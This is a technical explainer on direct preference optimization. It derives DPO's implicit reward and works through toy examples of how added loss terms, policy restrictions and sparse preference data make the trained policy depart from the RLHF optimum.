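# Which Added Loss Terms Preserve the Implicit Reward in Direct Preference Optimization

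## How direct preference optimization stores a reward in a policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgments of which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure in which developers train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO doesn't need the separate scoring model. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to the fact that anyone who has the trained model and the model it started from can compute a reward for any response from the two models' probabilities.

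Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes the quick spread of DPO to its simple code and the little compute it needs, and lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Many users also add their own terms to the DPO loss. Whether a reward can still be read from the trained model then depends on how DPO stores the reward, so the derivation comes before the discussion of added terms.

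### Preference pairs and the two-stage method

The training data is a set of preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt x, a response y_w that a person preferred (the winner, or chosen response) and a response y_l that the person passed over (the loser, or rejected response). Pairs can also come from rankings of several responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

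Turning such choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward r(x, y) and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of ln 2 (about 0.69) gives the higher-reward response two-to-one odds, and a lead of 3 gives it about a 95% chance. The reward difference is the log odds of the choice. The model predicts some disagreement in the labels, because the better response sometimes loses, and loses more often when the two rewards are close.

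Two-stage RLHF begins by fitting a reward model to the pairs. Developers adjust its parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model against the fitted reward. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, written π, because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It starts from a fixed copy of itself, the reference policy π_ref. The training objective is

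maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 is the weight of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

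The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and because a policy trained without the penalty may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already describes both stages and the penalty. The policy stage usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples responses from the model, scores them and shifts probability toward the better ones. PPO works, but it requires sampling text throughout training and running several models at once, and it can be unstable.

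### The optimum of the penalized objective

The policy-stage objective has an exact solution on paper. Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The derivation treats a whole response as one choice from an enormous menu (Rafailov, Hejna and Park (2024), in *From r to Q*, later reworked it token by token). Written as a sum over the menu, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

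Pull out a factor of −β and move the reward inside the logarithm, using r/β = log exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

This looks very much like a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets. The trouble is that the bracketed numbers do not sum to 1, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing by their sum fixes that. Let

Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)  and  π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

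Substituting π_r for the bracket leaves a stray log Z, and the objective becomes

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_r) + β log Z

Only the KL term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the unique maximizer is π = π_r. This policy, the KL-regularized optimum, is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled to sum to 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and the optimum as the posterior.

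The formula is hard to use because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model, so developers used reinforcement learning instead.

### From the optimum to a loss

DPO runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of π_r and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The reward of a response is β times the log of how much more probable the optimal policy makes it than the reference does, plus a constant. The constant still contains the intractable Z, but Z is the same for every response to the prompt, and Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences. In a comparison of two responses, β log Z appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and drops out:

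r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β log(π_r(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π_r(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, rearrange this to show that the policy's log odds between two responses equal the reference's log odds plus the reward difference divided by β. A high probability therefore doesn't prove a high reward, because the reward is reflected in how the policy differs from the reference. If the reference strongly favored the worse response, the optimal policy may still favor it, but less strongly than the reference did.

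For any policy π, optimal or not, the quantity

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

is its implicit reward. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from the two-stage method with r̂ in place of the separate reward model:

L(π) = −E[log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))]

DPO therefore fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, but it uses only reward models of a special form. The optimal policy for such a reward model is the network being trained, so finding it takes no further computation. "Score" here means the quantity a loss compares between the two responses. In plain DPO, the score is the implicit reward. Computing it for both responses requires the log probabilities of two existing texts under two models, but no sampling.

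The gradient shows what an update does. The derivative of log σ(u) is σ(−u), and the reference terms vanish because the reference is fixed, which leaves

∇L = −β E[ σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)) ]

Training steps move against this gradient, so they raise the winner's log probability relative to the loser's, and the factor in front sets how strongly. When the implicit reward already puts the winner ahead by 3, the weight is about 0.05 and the pair has little effect. When it puts the loser ahead by 3, the weight is about 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues regard this weighting as essential. They also tried a baseline that simply raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, and on summarization it produced line after line of the word "when".

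The main test of the optimization used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier standing in for the true reward. This made it possible to measure both each policy's reward and its drift from the reference. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of drift, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. By definition, no policy can earn more reward than the KL-regularized optimum of the true reward at the same drift, so the PPO runs must not have reached the optimum that both methods aim for. The result is good evidence that DPO is easier to optimize than PPO, but it does little to test whether they share an optimum, a claim that rests on the algebra.

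### Which rewards the preferences can tell apart

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, that is, if r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x) for some function f. They prove in two lemmas that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and have the same KL-regularized optimum. The probabilities match because f(x) cancels in every difference, and the optima match because the factor exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both the numerator of π_r and its normalizer Z. No amount of preference data can therefore separate two equivalent rewards, but finding the optimal policy does not require separating them.

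Theorem 1 of the paper shows that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref), as long as the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Restricting rewards to this form therefore excludes no class. The proof subtracts β log Z from any reward r in the class. Because Z depends only on the prompt, the resulting reward is still in the class, and by the inverted formula it equals β log(π_r/π_ref). A further proposition shows that each class contains only one reward of this form. If two of them differed by f(x), one policy would be exp(f(x)/β) times the other, and since the probabilities in each policy must sum to 1, f(x) must be zero.

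DPO recovers the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Explicit reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss have the same limit, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The InstructGPT developers used this freedom to shift their reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average. In DPO, the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 sets the constant, regardless of how good the responses are, so an implicit reward of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the first response is better.

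If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, preference data determine the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Doubling every reward, for example, would change a preference probability of 4/5 to 16/17.

### A three-response example

A small example that can be worked by hand illustrates all of this. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, a, b and c, with rewards ln 4, ln 2 and 0. Let β = 1, let the reference policy give each response a probability of 1/3, and let the data contain the pairs a–b, b–c and a–c equally often. Response a is two units long, and b and c are one unit each. These lengths don't affect plain DPO, but they will matter for the length corrections.

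Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer a to b with probability 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, b to c with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, and a to c with probability 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5.

The population minimizer is the policy that minimizes the DPO loss, given unlimited data and a model able to represent any distribution. If the first response in a pair wins with probability p, and u is its score minus the second's, the pair's average loss is −p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u). The slope of this loss in u is σ(u) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(u) = p, meaning the model's predicted preference matches the real one. The three pairs therefore require score differences of ln 2, ln 2 and ln 4. One policy can meet all three because the first two differences add up to the third.

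With β = 1 and a uniform reference, a score difference is the log of a probability ratio, so π(a) = 2π(b) and π(b) = 2π(c). Since the probabilities sum to 1, they are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

Solving the reinforcement learning objective gives the same policy. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r) gives 4/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which sum to Z = 7/3, and dividing by Z gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. This policy scores ln(7/3), or about 0.85, on the penalized objective, while the reference policy scores 0.69. Always answering a gives the highest reward, ln 4, but the KL penalty of ln 3 reduces the score to 0.29.

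Now suppose that an auditor receives the two models and β but never sees the rewards. The implicit reward of a is ln(4/7 ÷ 1/3) = ln(12/7), about 0.54, and the same calculation for b and c gives the rest:

| Response | True reward | Reference | Trained policy | Implicit reward | Implicit reward, shifted so that c is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 1/3 | 4/7 | 0.54 | 1.39 |
| b | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 1/3 | 2/7 | −0.15 | 0.69 |
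| c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/7 | −0.85 | 0 |

Each implicit reward is too low by log(7/3), the missing β log Z, but the differences between the rewards are correct. The auditor learns that a beats b by ln 2 and c by ln 4. The auditor cannot tell from the policy whether c is a decent answer or a terrible one, because rewards of ln 4 − 50, ln 2 − 50 and −50 would have led to the same labels and the same model.

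### Why people add terms

Users of DPO have reported several problems in practice. One is long answers. Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected difficulties of RLHF, and Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so labels from such a judge may reward padding. Another problem is that the loss depends only on the gap between the winning and losing answers. Lambert describes how the probabilities of both often fall, the loser's faster, so the model becomes less likely to write the answers that people chose. A third is that plain DPO gives narrow and obvious preferences equal weight, even though labelers often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Practitioners have responded by adding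 margins, supervised losses, length corrections, and entropy and exploration bonuses. Any such term changes the loss, and the policy that minimizes the new loss need not be π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z for the reward r behind the labels.

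## What the equivalence claims and how an added term can break it

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as implicitly optimizing the same objective as RLHF. This statement combines two claims. The first is that, at the minimum of the loss, score differences equal the reward differences behind the labels. The second is that the policy is the KL-regularized optimum of that score. In plain DPO, both claims are true given unlimited data, Bradley-Terry choices and a model that can represent any distribution, so people rarely separate them. An added loss term can make either claim false while the other remains true.

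### Reward fit and policy optimality

The name for the first condition here is reward fit. If s(y) is the score of a response and r(y) its true reward, reward fit means that

s(y₁) − s(y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂)

for every pair of responses to a prompt, at the population minimizer. The second condition, policy optimality, means that

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives a condition that is easier to check. Policy optimality holds exactly when the score s(y) minus the implicit reward β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response y to the prompt. In plain DPO the score is the implicit reward, so the difference is zero and policy optimality always holds. Only reward fit then depends on the data and the training.

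Suppose a programmer doubles the score by mistake in the three-response example, so that the loss uses 2 log(π/π_ref) while the documentation still gives β = 1. Fitting the labels still requires a score difference of ln 2 between a and b and between b and c, so each step from a to b to c divides the probability by √2, and the policy is about 0.453, 0.320 and 0.227. Reward fit holds for the doubled score, but policy optimality fails because the optimal policy for that score at β = 1 is still 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. An auditor who computes the implicit reward with β = 1 gets half of every true difference.

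This mistake is easy to repair because the loss is plain DPO with β = 2. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a reward by a factor changes the optimum in the same way as dividing β by that factor. Most added terms do not simply rescale the reward.

### Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward

The opposite failure, policy optimality without reward fit, is more common and easier to miss. It comes from a short identity.

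Take any policy π that gives every response a positive probability, however it came about. Now run ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning with π's own implicit reward r̂ as the reward, and let q stand for a candidate policy. The objective is

J(q) = Σ q(y) · [β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(q(y)/π_ref(y))]

The reference terms cancel, which leaves

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/π(y)) = −β KL(q ‖ π)

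The unique maximizer is therefore q = π, for the same reason as in the DPO derivation. The argument does not involve preferences, labels or the training loss.

Lamparth and colleagues state this as the first half of a lemma, which requires only that π puts no probability where the reference puts none. The second half is that if π is the optimum of some explicit reward, its implicit reward equals that reward up to a constant for each prompt. An auditor wants the second half, but unlike the first, it requires π to be the optimum of a reward that someone can write down independently of π.

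The first half of the equivalence establishes little, because it holds for any fine-tuned model, whatever its training data. If every label in the three-response example is flipped, so that the data favor c over b and b over a, DPO yields a policy with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 for a, b and c. Its implicit reward places c above a by ln 4, which reverses the original ranking, but the policy is still the exact KL-regularized optimum for that reward. A model fine-tuned only on recipes also has an implicit reward relative to its starting point, and is optimal for it.

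Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, use the identity where the training data contain no single reward. They train models to write programs and check each program with several tests. One program ranks above another only if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more, and programs with conflicting results stay unranked. Their loss uses DPO's score, so each policy during training is optimal for its own implicit reward, which they prove with the same cancellation. They note that the identity "does not assert maximization of a fixed scalar verifier reward", and the implicit reward changes with the policy throughout training.

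Pointing out that the trained policy is still the optimum of its implicit reward doesn't justify a modified DPO loss, because the same is true of a policy trained with any other loss. A justification has to address how that implicit reward relates to the reward behind the labels.

### Reward-stage and policy-stage terms

Suppose we add a penalty αΩ(π) to the DPO loss, where Ω is some function of the policy and α sets its weight. The result is not equivalent to RLHF with the same penalty added to the reinforcement learning objective, even if training is perfect.

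The two-stage method offers two places for a penalty. A reward-stage term changes how developers fit the reward. A policy-stage term goes into the objective that the policy maximizes afterwards. To find out where a penalty on the DPO loss belongs, recall that for an unrestricted policy, rewards and policies correspond one to one once we ignore constants for each prompt, and that the DPO loss of a policy is the reward-model loss of its implicit reward. Searching over policies for the smallest value of

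L_DPO(π) + αΩ(π)

is therefore the same as searching over rewards for the smallest value of

L_RM(r) + αΩ(π_r)

and then running ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning on the reward that comes out. The penalty acts entirely at the reward stage, and the second stage contains no trace of it.

The policy-stage version fits r without any penalty and then maximizes

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − αΩ(π)

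Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, gives

r̂(y) = r(y) − α · ∂Ω/∂π(y) + constant

When the penalty is added at the policy stage, the implicit reward is the true reward minus the rate at which the penalty increases with the response's probability. When it is added at the reward stage, training balances the penalty against the fit to the labels, and the resulting implicit reward depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

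The three-response example shows the difference in numbers. Let Ω be the sum of the squared probabilities, which is smallest for a uniform policy, and let α = 1:

| Where the penalty acts | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Implicit reward of a minus b | Implicit reward of b minus c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reward stage (added to the DPO loss) | 0.444 | 0.339 | 0.217 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
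| Policy stage (added to the RL objective) | 0.474 | 0.322 | 0.204 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

Both penalties flatten the policy, but in different ways. The formula for policy-stage terms accounts for the readings in the last row, where the a–b difference is ln 2 − 2 × (0.474 − 0.322), or 0.39. An auditor who knows α can therefore add 2π(y) back to each implicit reward and recover the true differences. For the middle row, the auditor would also need to know the mix of pairs in the training data.

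In this example, no α at the policy stage reproduces the DPO policy, so the two versions differ in more than the strength of the penalty. Matching the DPO policy's a–b difference would take a policy-stage α of about 2, but matching its b–c difference would take about 1.

Lamparth and colleagues make a related distinction between two ways of trying to remove a bias, such as a preference for long answers, from a model trained with DPO. A developer can edit the implicit reward directly and solve for the optimum of the edited reward, or change the loss or the preference data and train again. Retraining produces a new policy with its own implicit reward, which generally differs from the edited one even if both attempts target the same bias.

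### When training restricts the policy

The argument so far assumes that the optimizer can reach any distribution. Theorem 3 of *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that when policies are restricted to a smaller set, minimizing the DPO loss over that set can give a different solution from maximizing the RLHF objective over it with the true reward. Such restrictions are common in practice. The paper's examples include limited model capacity, early stopping, weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small), dropout and machine precision. Training for one pass over the data at a fixed learning rate also restricts the policy to what a limited number of updates can reach.

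The theorem fits the distinction between the two stages. Restricting the policy to an allowed set is equivalent to adding a penalty that is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. Restricted DPO fits a reward of restricted form, whose optimal policy is automatically in the set. Restricted RLHF starts from the unrestricted reward and then searches the set for the best policy. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), DPO's key assumption is that the model can represent the closed-form optimum.

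The proof uses a case small enough to follow by hand. A prompt has two responses, the reference gives each a probability of 1/2, and β = 1. If people prefer the first response with probability p, the KL-regularized optimum π* is simply (p, 1 − p). Maximizing the RLHF objective then means minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), by the same algebra that produced the optimum in the first place. For DPO, the predicted chance that the first response wins is π(1)/(π(1) + π(2)), which is just π(1), so the average loss is

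−p log π(1) − (1 − p) log π(2) = KL(π* ‖ π) + constant

The two methods use the same divergence with its arguments in opposite order. The version with the target first, KL(π* ‖ π), is often called the forward KL, and the other the reverse KL. Both are zero when π = π*, which is why the unrestricted solutions agree. Otherwise, the forward KL penalizes the policy heavily for giving little probability to a response that the target often produces, while the reverse KL does so for giving substantial probability to a response that the target almost never produces.

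With one prompt and two responses, a simple cap on π(1) wouldn't separate the methods, because both divergences shrink steadily as π(1) approaches p. Differences appear when the same parameters have to serve several prompts. For example, a very small model might have to use a single value of π(1) for two equally frequent prompts, where people split evenly on one and prefer the first response 99% of the time on the other. The best forward-KL value is the average of the two preference probabilities, about 0.75. The best reverse-KL value comes from averaging the log odds, 0 and 4.6, which gives 2.3, or a probability of about 0.91. In effect, DPO averages people's choices while RLHF averages the rewards. Neither answer seems mistaken by its own standard of fit, and the unrestricted equivalence gives no reason to prefer either.

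Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment on a problem much like the three-response example. The target probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reference probabilities were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and β was 0.1. They trained one policy with DPO and another on the RLHF objective with the true reward, for 100 epochs each, and added the same penalty α‖π‖² to both losses as a stand-in for weight decay. The distance between the two policies was negligible at α = 0 and grew considerably as α increased.

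The agreement at α = 0 is a weaker check than it looks. With β = 0.1, the shared optimum multiplies each reference probability by the tenth power of the target probability, which puts about 99.9% on the best response. Any two methods that strongly favored the best response would also have agreed. The separation at positive α is also hard to interpret, because the DPO loss is in units of log likelihood and the RLHF loss is in units of reward, so the same α may not be equally strong in both. The failed search for a matching α showed that unequal strength can't be the whole explanation in general. The gap also can't keep growing as α increases, because a large enough penalty makes both policies uniform.

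The theorem establishes that the solutions can differ, but a policy with three parameters can't show by how much they differ in a real language model with billions. Hu and colleagues conclude that DPO's practical success doesn't necessarily come from its link to RLHF, and that people should judge the loss by how it behaves under the restrictions of actual training. In support, they derive the same loss from a simple Gaussian estimation model that involves no reward or reinforcement learning. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) repeats the point about early stopping and weight decay, and *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is devoted to it.

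Self-optimality still holds under early stopping or weight decay, meaning the trained policy is the exact optimum, over all policies, of its own implicit reward. These restrictions make that reward fit the preference data less well.

### Five possible outcomes

An added term can leave the trained policy in one of five relations to the true reward r:

| Outcome | What the minimizer is | What the implicit reward contains |
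|---|---|---|
| Same optimum | The KL-regularized optimum of r | r, up to a constant for each prompt |
| Stated modified reward | The KL-regularized optimum of r plus a known number for each response | The modified reward, from which an auditor can subtract the known number |
| Another divergence | The optimum of r under a penalty other than KL | A distorted r, which a different formula can correct |
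| Deliberately biased reward | The KL-regularized optimum of a reward that the term shifts or shrinks on purpose | The biased reward |
| No stated meaning | A policy with no known link to r beyond self-optimality | Numbers that nobody can interpret without further analysis |

The effect of the squared-probability penalty depends on the stage at which it is added. At the policy stage, it combines with the KL term to form a new measure of distance from the uniform reference, and adding 2απ(y) to the implicit reward recovers r (the third outcome). At the reward stage, it shrinks the fitted reward (the fourth outcome).

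The line between the fourth and fifth outcomes is partly a matter of judgment. Every policy has an implicit reward, but in the fifth outcome nobody can specify that reward before training, or say how it departs from r, without first solving for the policy. A developer who chose a penalty to shrink extreme rewards can reasonably claim the fourth outcome. The claim is weaker if the developer added the same penalty to stabilize training and never worked out its effect on the reward, even though the resulting model is identical.

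### A test for any added term

Finding the right row takes five steps, all for a single prompt:

1. Write the population loss. Each pair of responses contributes its frequency in the data times its average loss, with the winner determined by the true preference probability. Then include the added term.
2. Set the derivative to zero. If the term acts only inside the comparison, treat each pair's score difference as a free variable at first. If it acts on the policy itself, differentiate with respect to the probabilities and keep their sum at 1.
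3. Solve for the score differences and compare them with the true reward differences. If they match, reward fit holds.
4. Check that the differences add up around every triangle of responses: a minus b, plus b minus c, must equal a minus c.
5. Check policy optimality by subtracting the implicit reward from the score. The result must be the same for every response.

The fourth step matters because the second treats pairs as independent, which they aren't, since each response has only one score. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about preferences in general. Even a completely unrestricted score can't reproduce arbitrary preference log odds, because score differences must sum to zero around each triangle of responses. A larger network therefore can't remove this limit. The paper introduces the triangle curl to measure violations of this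 constraint. The curl is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry reward can explain the preferences.

Plain DPO passes in the three-response example, since ln 2 + ln 2 = ln 4. Now suppose an added term lowers the target for a over c from ln 4 to ln 2, as if people preferred a to c only two times in three, and leaves the other two targets alone. All three targets are now ln 2, and no set of scores can meet them all. With equally frequent pairs, the minimizer places a above b by 0.47, b above c by 0.47 and a above c by 0.94, so it misses every target. If pairs of a and c are ten times as frequent as each of the others, a's lead over c drops to 0.73. The implicit reward then depends on which comparisons the developers collected, even though people's preferences stayed the same.

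For a term that acts on the policy itself, such as the squared-probability penalty, the triangle always closes because all the scores come from one policy. The result then depends mainly on the third step. Sometimes the solved differences equal the true ones plus a known number for each response, and sometimes they also depend on the pair frequencies, as in the middle row of the penalty table.

The fifth step detects a different kind of change, in which the loss compares something other than the implicit reward. The programmer's doubled score passes the first four steps but fails the fifth, because subtracting the implicit reward from it leaves a second copy of the implicit reward, which varies from response to response.

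## Where plain DPO already misses the reinforcement learning optimum

Plain DPO is the standard for judging added terms, but real training runs rarely meet the conditions under which it matches RLHF. A developer who finds that the implicit reward makes no sense after adding a term may therefore blame the term for a fault that plain DPO already had.

### One label for each pair

Some public preference datasets have two responses and a single label for each prompt. One response therefore wins every recorded comparison, and the fitted preference p is 1. The pair's average loss reduces to −log σ(u), which keeps falling as the score difference u grows, so no finite u minimizes it. Since the winner's probability can't exceed 1, u can grow without bound only if the loser's probability goes to zero. The reference adds a finite term to u and β scales the whole expression, so neither changes this limit.

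Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, reach the same result from the reward side. If one response always beats another, a Bradley-Terry reward can fit that preference only with an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy for such a reward never produces the loser, whatever the value of β. They add that a true preference of 0.8 can easily look like certainty when there are only a few labels. In the three-response example, people prefer a to b two times in three, so three independent labels on that pair will be unanimous a third of the time. Hu and colleagues extend the argument to f-DPO, a family of losses that replaces the KL divergence with other divergences. With one label per pair, the minimizers of these losses also do not depend on the reference, whatever the value of β.

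Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy over three responses, using one label per pair and a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top response at every β they tried. In the three-response example, the same labels would give probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 instead of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If an auditor reads the implicit reward before the policy reaches that point, its value mostly reflects how long training ran.

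In theory, the two-stage method has the same problem, because a reward model fitted to the same labels also diverges. Both methods then miss the optimum for the reward that people actually have. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage training avoids this in practice because developers regularize the reward model. The regularized model underfits, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model that could underfit in this way.

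DPO models still resemble their references, and larger values of β keep them closer, because training stops early. Suppose it stops once the predicted preference for each winner reaches 99%, which takes a score difference of 4.6. The policy's log odds have then moved from the reference's by 4.6 at β = 1 and by 46 at β = 0.1. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that β can limit how fast the policy approaches the DPO optimum but cannot change that optimum. But stopping early restricts the policy, and this restriction can itself make DPO's result differ from RLHF's.

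Other losses avoid the divergence by giving the score difference a finite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), whose loss is smallest when the winner's log odds over the loser have risen by 1/(2β) relative to the reference, and grows if they rise further. With two responses, a uniform reference and β = 1, the winner's probability ends at 62%. Fisch and colleagues first fit an explicit reward model, then train the policy with a squared error loss to match its implicit reward differences to the explicit ones. They prove that this recovers the KL-regularized optimum of the explicit reward if the training pairs cover every possible response.

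### Responses that no pair contains

That proviso matters a great deal. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show why with a case that has only one comparison. There are three responses, the data say that a beats b, and c appears in no pair. If the reference gives a and b the same probability, the DPO loss is

log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β)

The loss reaches its lowest value, zero, whenever π(b) = 0 and π(a) is positive. It is therefore zero both for a policy that always answers a and for one that answers a 10% of the time and c the other 90%.

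Xu and colleagues use this case to prove that the policies PPO can reach are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. In their version, the reference policy gives a and b probability one half each and c zero. Any probability on c then incurs an infinite KL penalty, so the only RLHF optimum is to always answer a. The proof depends on c having zero reference probability. With the uniform reference of the three-response example, the 10–0–90 policy is the RLHF optimum (in the limit) of a reward that places c above a by ln 9, or about 2.2, and b infinitely far below both. Training a reward model could equally have produced that reward, because the data contain no information about c. A language model gives every text some positive probability, so the strict inclusion doesn't carry over to it.

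The example is still relevant when the reference gives c a tiny probability instead of zero. If that probability is one in a million, a separate reward model has to score c above a by about 15 before RLHF at β = 1 moves 90% of the probability to c. A reward model that has never seen c could make an error that large, but it would be very unusual. In DPO, the implicit reward for c is only a by-product of where the network's probability happens to go, and the loss does nothing to stop that probability from moving to c. Adding a supervised loss on the winner would oppose this shift by rewarding a high π(a).

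More labels on the same pair don't help. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) observe in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying both compared probabilities by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged. If unlimited labels show that people prefer a to b two times in three, minimizing the loss only requires π(a) = 2π(b). The correct policy, which gives a, b and c probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, is a minimizer, but so is a policy that gives them 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97. Both give the right reward difference between a and b, but the second gives c, the worst response, an implicit reward 4.6 higher than b's.

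Which minimizer training finds depends on how the model's parameters link its responses. In the simplest case, a softmax with one free parameter per response, the gradient of log π(a) − log π(b) raises a's parameter, lowers b's by the same amount and leaves c's unchanged. Starting from the uniform reference, training on a single label for a over b ends with all the probability on a, which is the answer Xu and colleagues want. If a is preferred to b two-to-one, training ends at 0.453 for a, 0.227 for b and 0.320 for c. The implicit reward of c is then halfway between those of a and b, although no label compared c with anything.

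Because neural networks share parameters between responses, c's probability can rise. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight responses each, using data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. Their reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept the probabilities of those responses low, which the researchers attribute to the explicit KL penalty. This toy problem shows that the effect can occur, but not how often it does.

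Fisch and colleagues work out a case where the direction of the drift is predictable. Their model picks each word independently from one shared distribution. For example, suppose the vocabulary has five words, the reference is uniform, the winner is "the answer is yes" and the loser is "the answer is no". Training raises the parameter for "yes", lowers the one for "no" and leaves the rest unchanged. When the parameter for "yes" has risen by 3, the text "yes yes yes yes" has a probability of 57%, while the winner's probability has fallen from 0.16% to 0.007%. At β = 1, the implicit reward of the winner is 6 above that of the loser, which matches the label, but the implicit reward of "yes yes yes yes" is 9 above that of the winner.

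A language model conditions each word on the ones before it, so it should not fail in exactly this way. The general result in the same paper requires weaker assumptions. If no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, a policy minimizes the DPO loss exactly when the total probability of all losers goes to zero and every winner keeps some probability, however small. Such a policy can therefore put nearly all of its probability on text outside the dataset.

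### A policy class too small for the reward

Better data would fix both of these problems. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) describe another that would remain even with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels on every pair. It arises when the model can't represent the optimal policy for the true reward, which they argue is the normal situation because a language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses.

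Their example is close to the three-response example, but the policy has a single parameter θ. The rewards of a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0, which are the rewards from the three-response example divided by ln 2. The reference is uniform and β = 1. The policy gives a, b and c probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Increasing θ makes b more likely and a less likely, so b can be more likely than c only if a is less likely than c.

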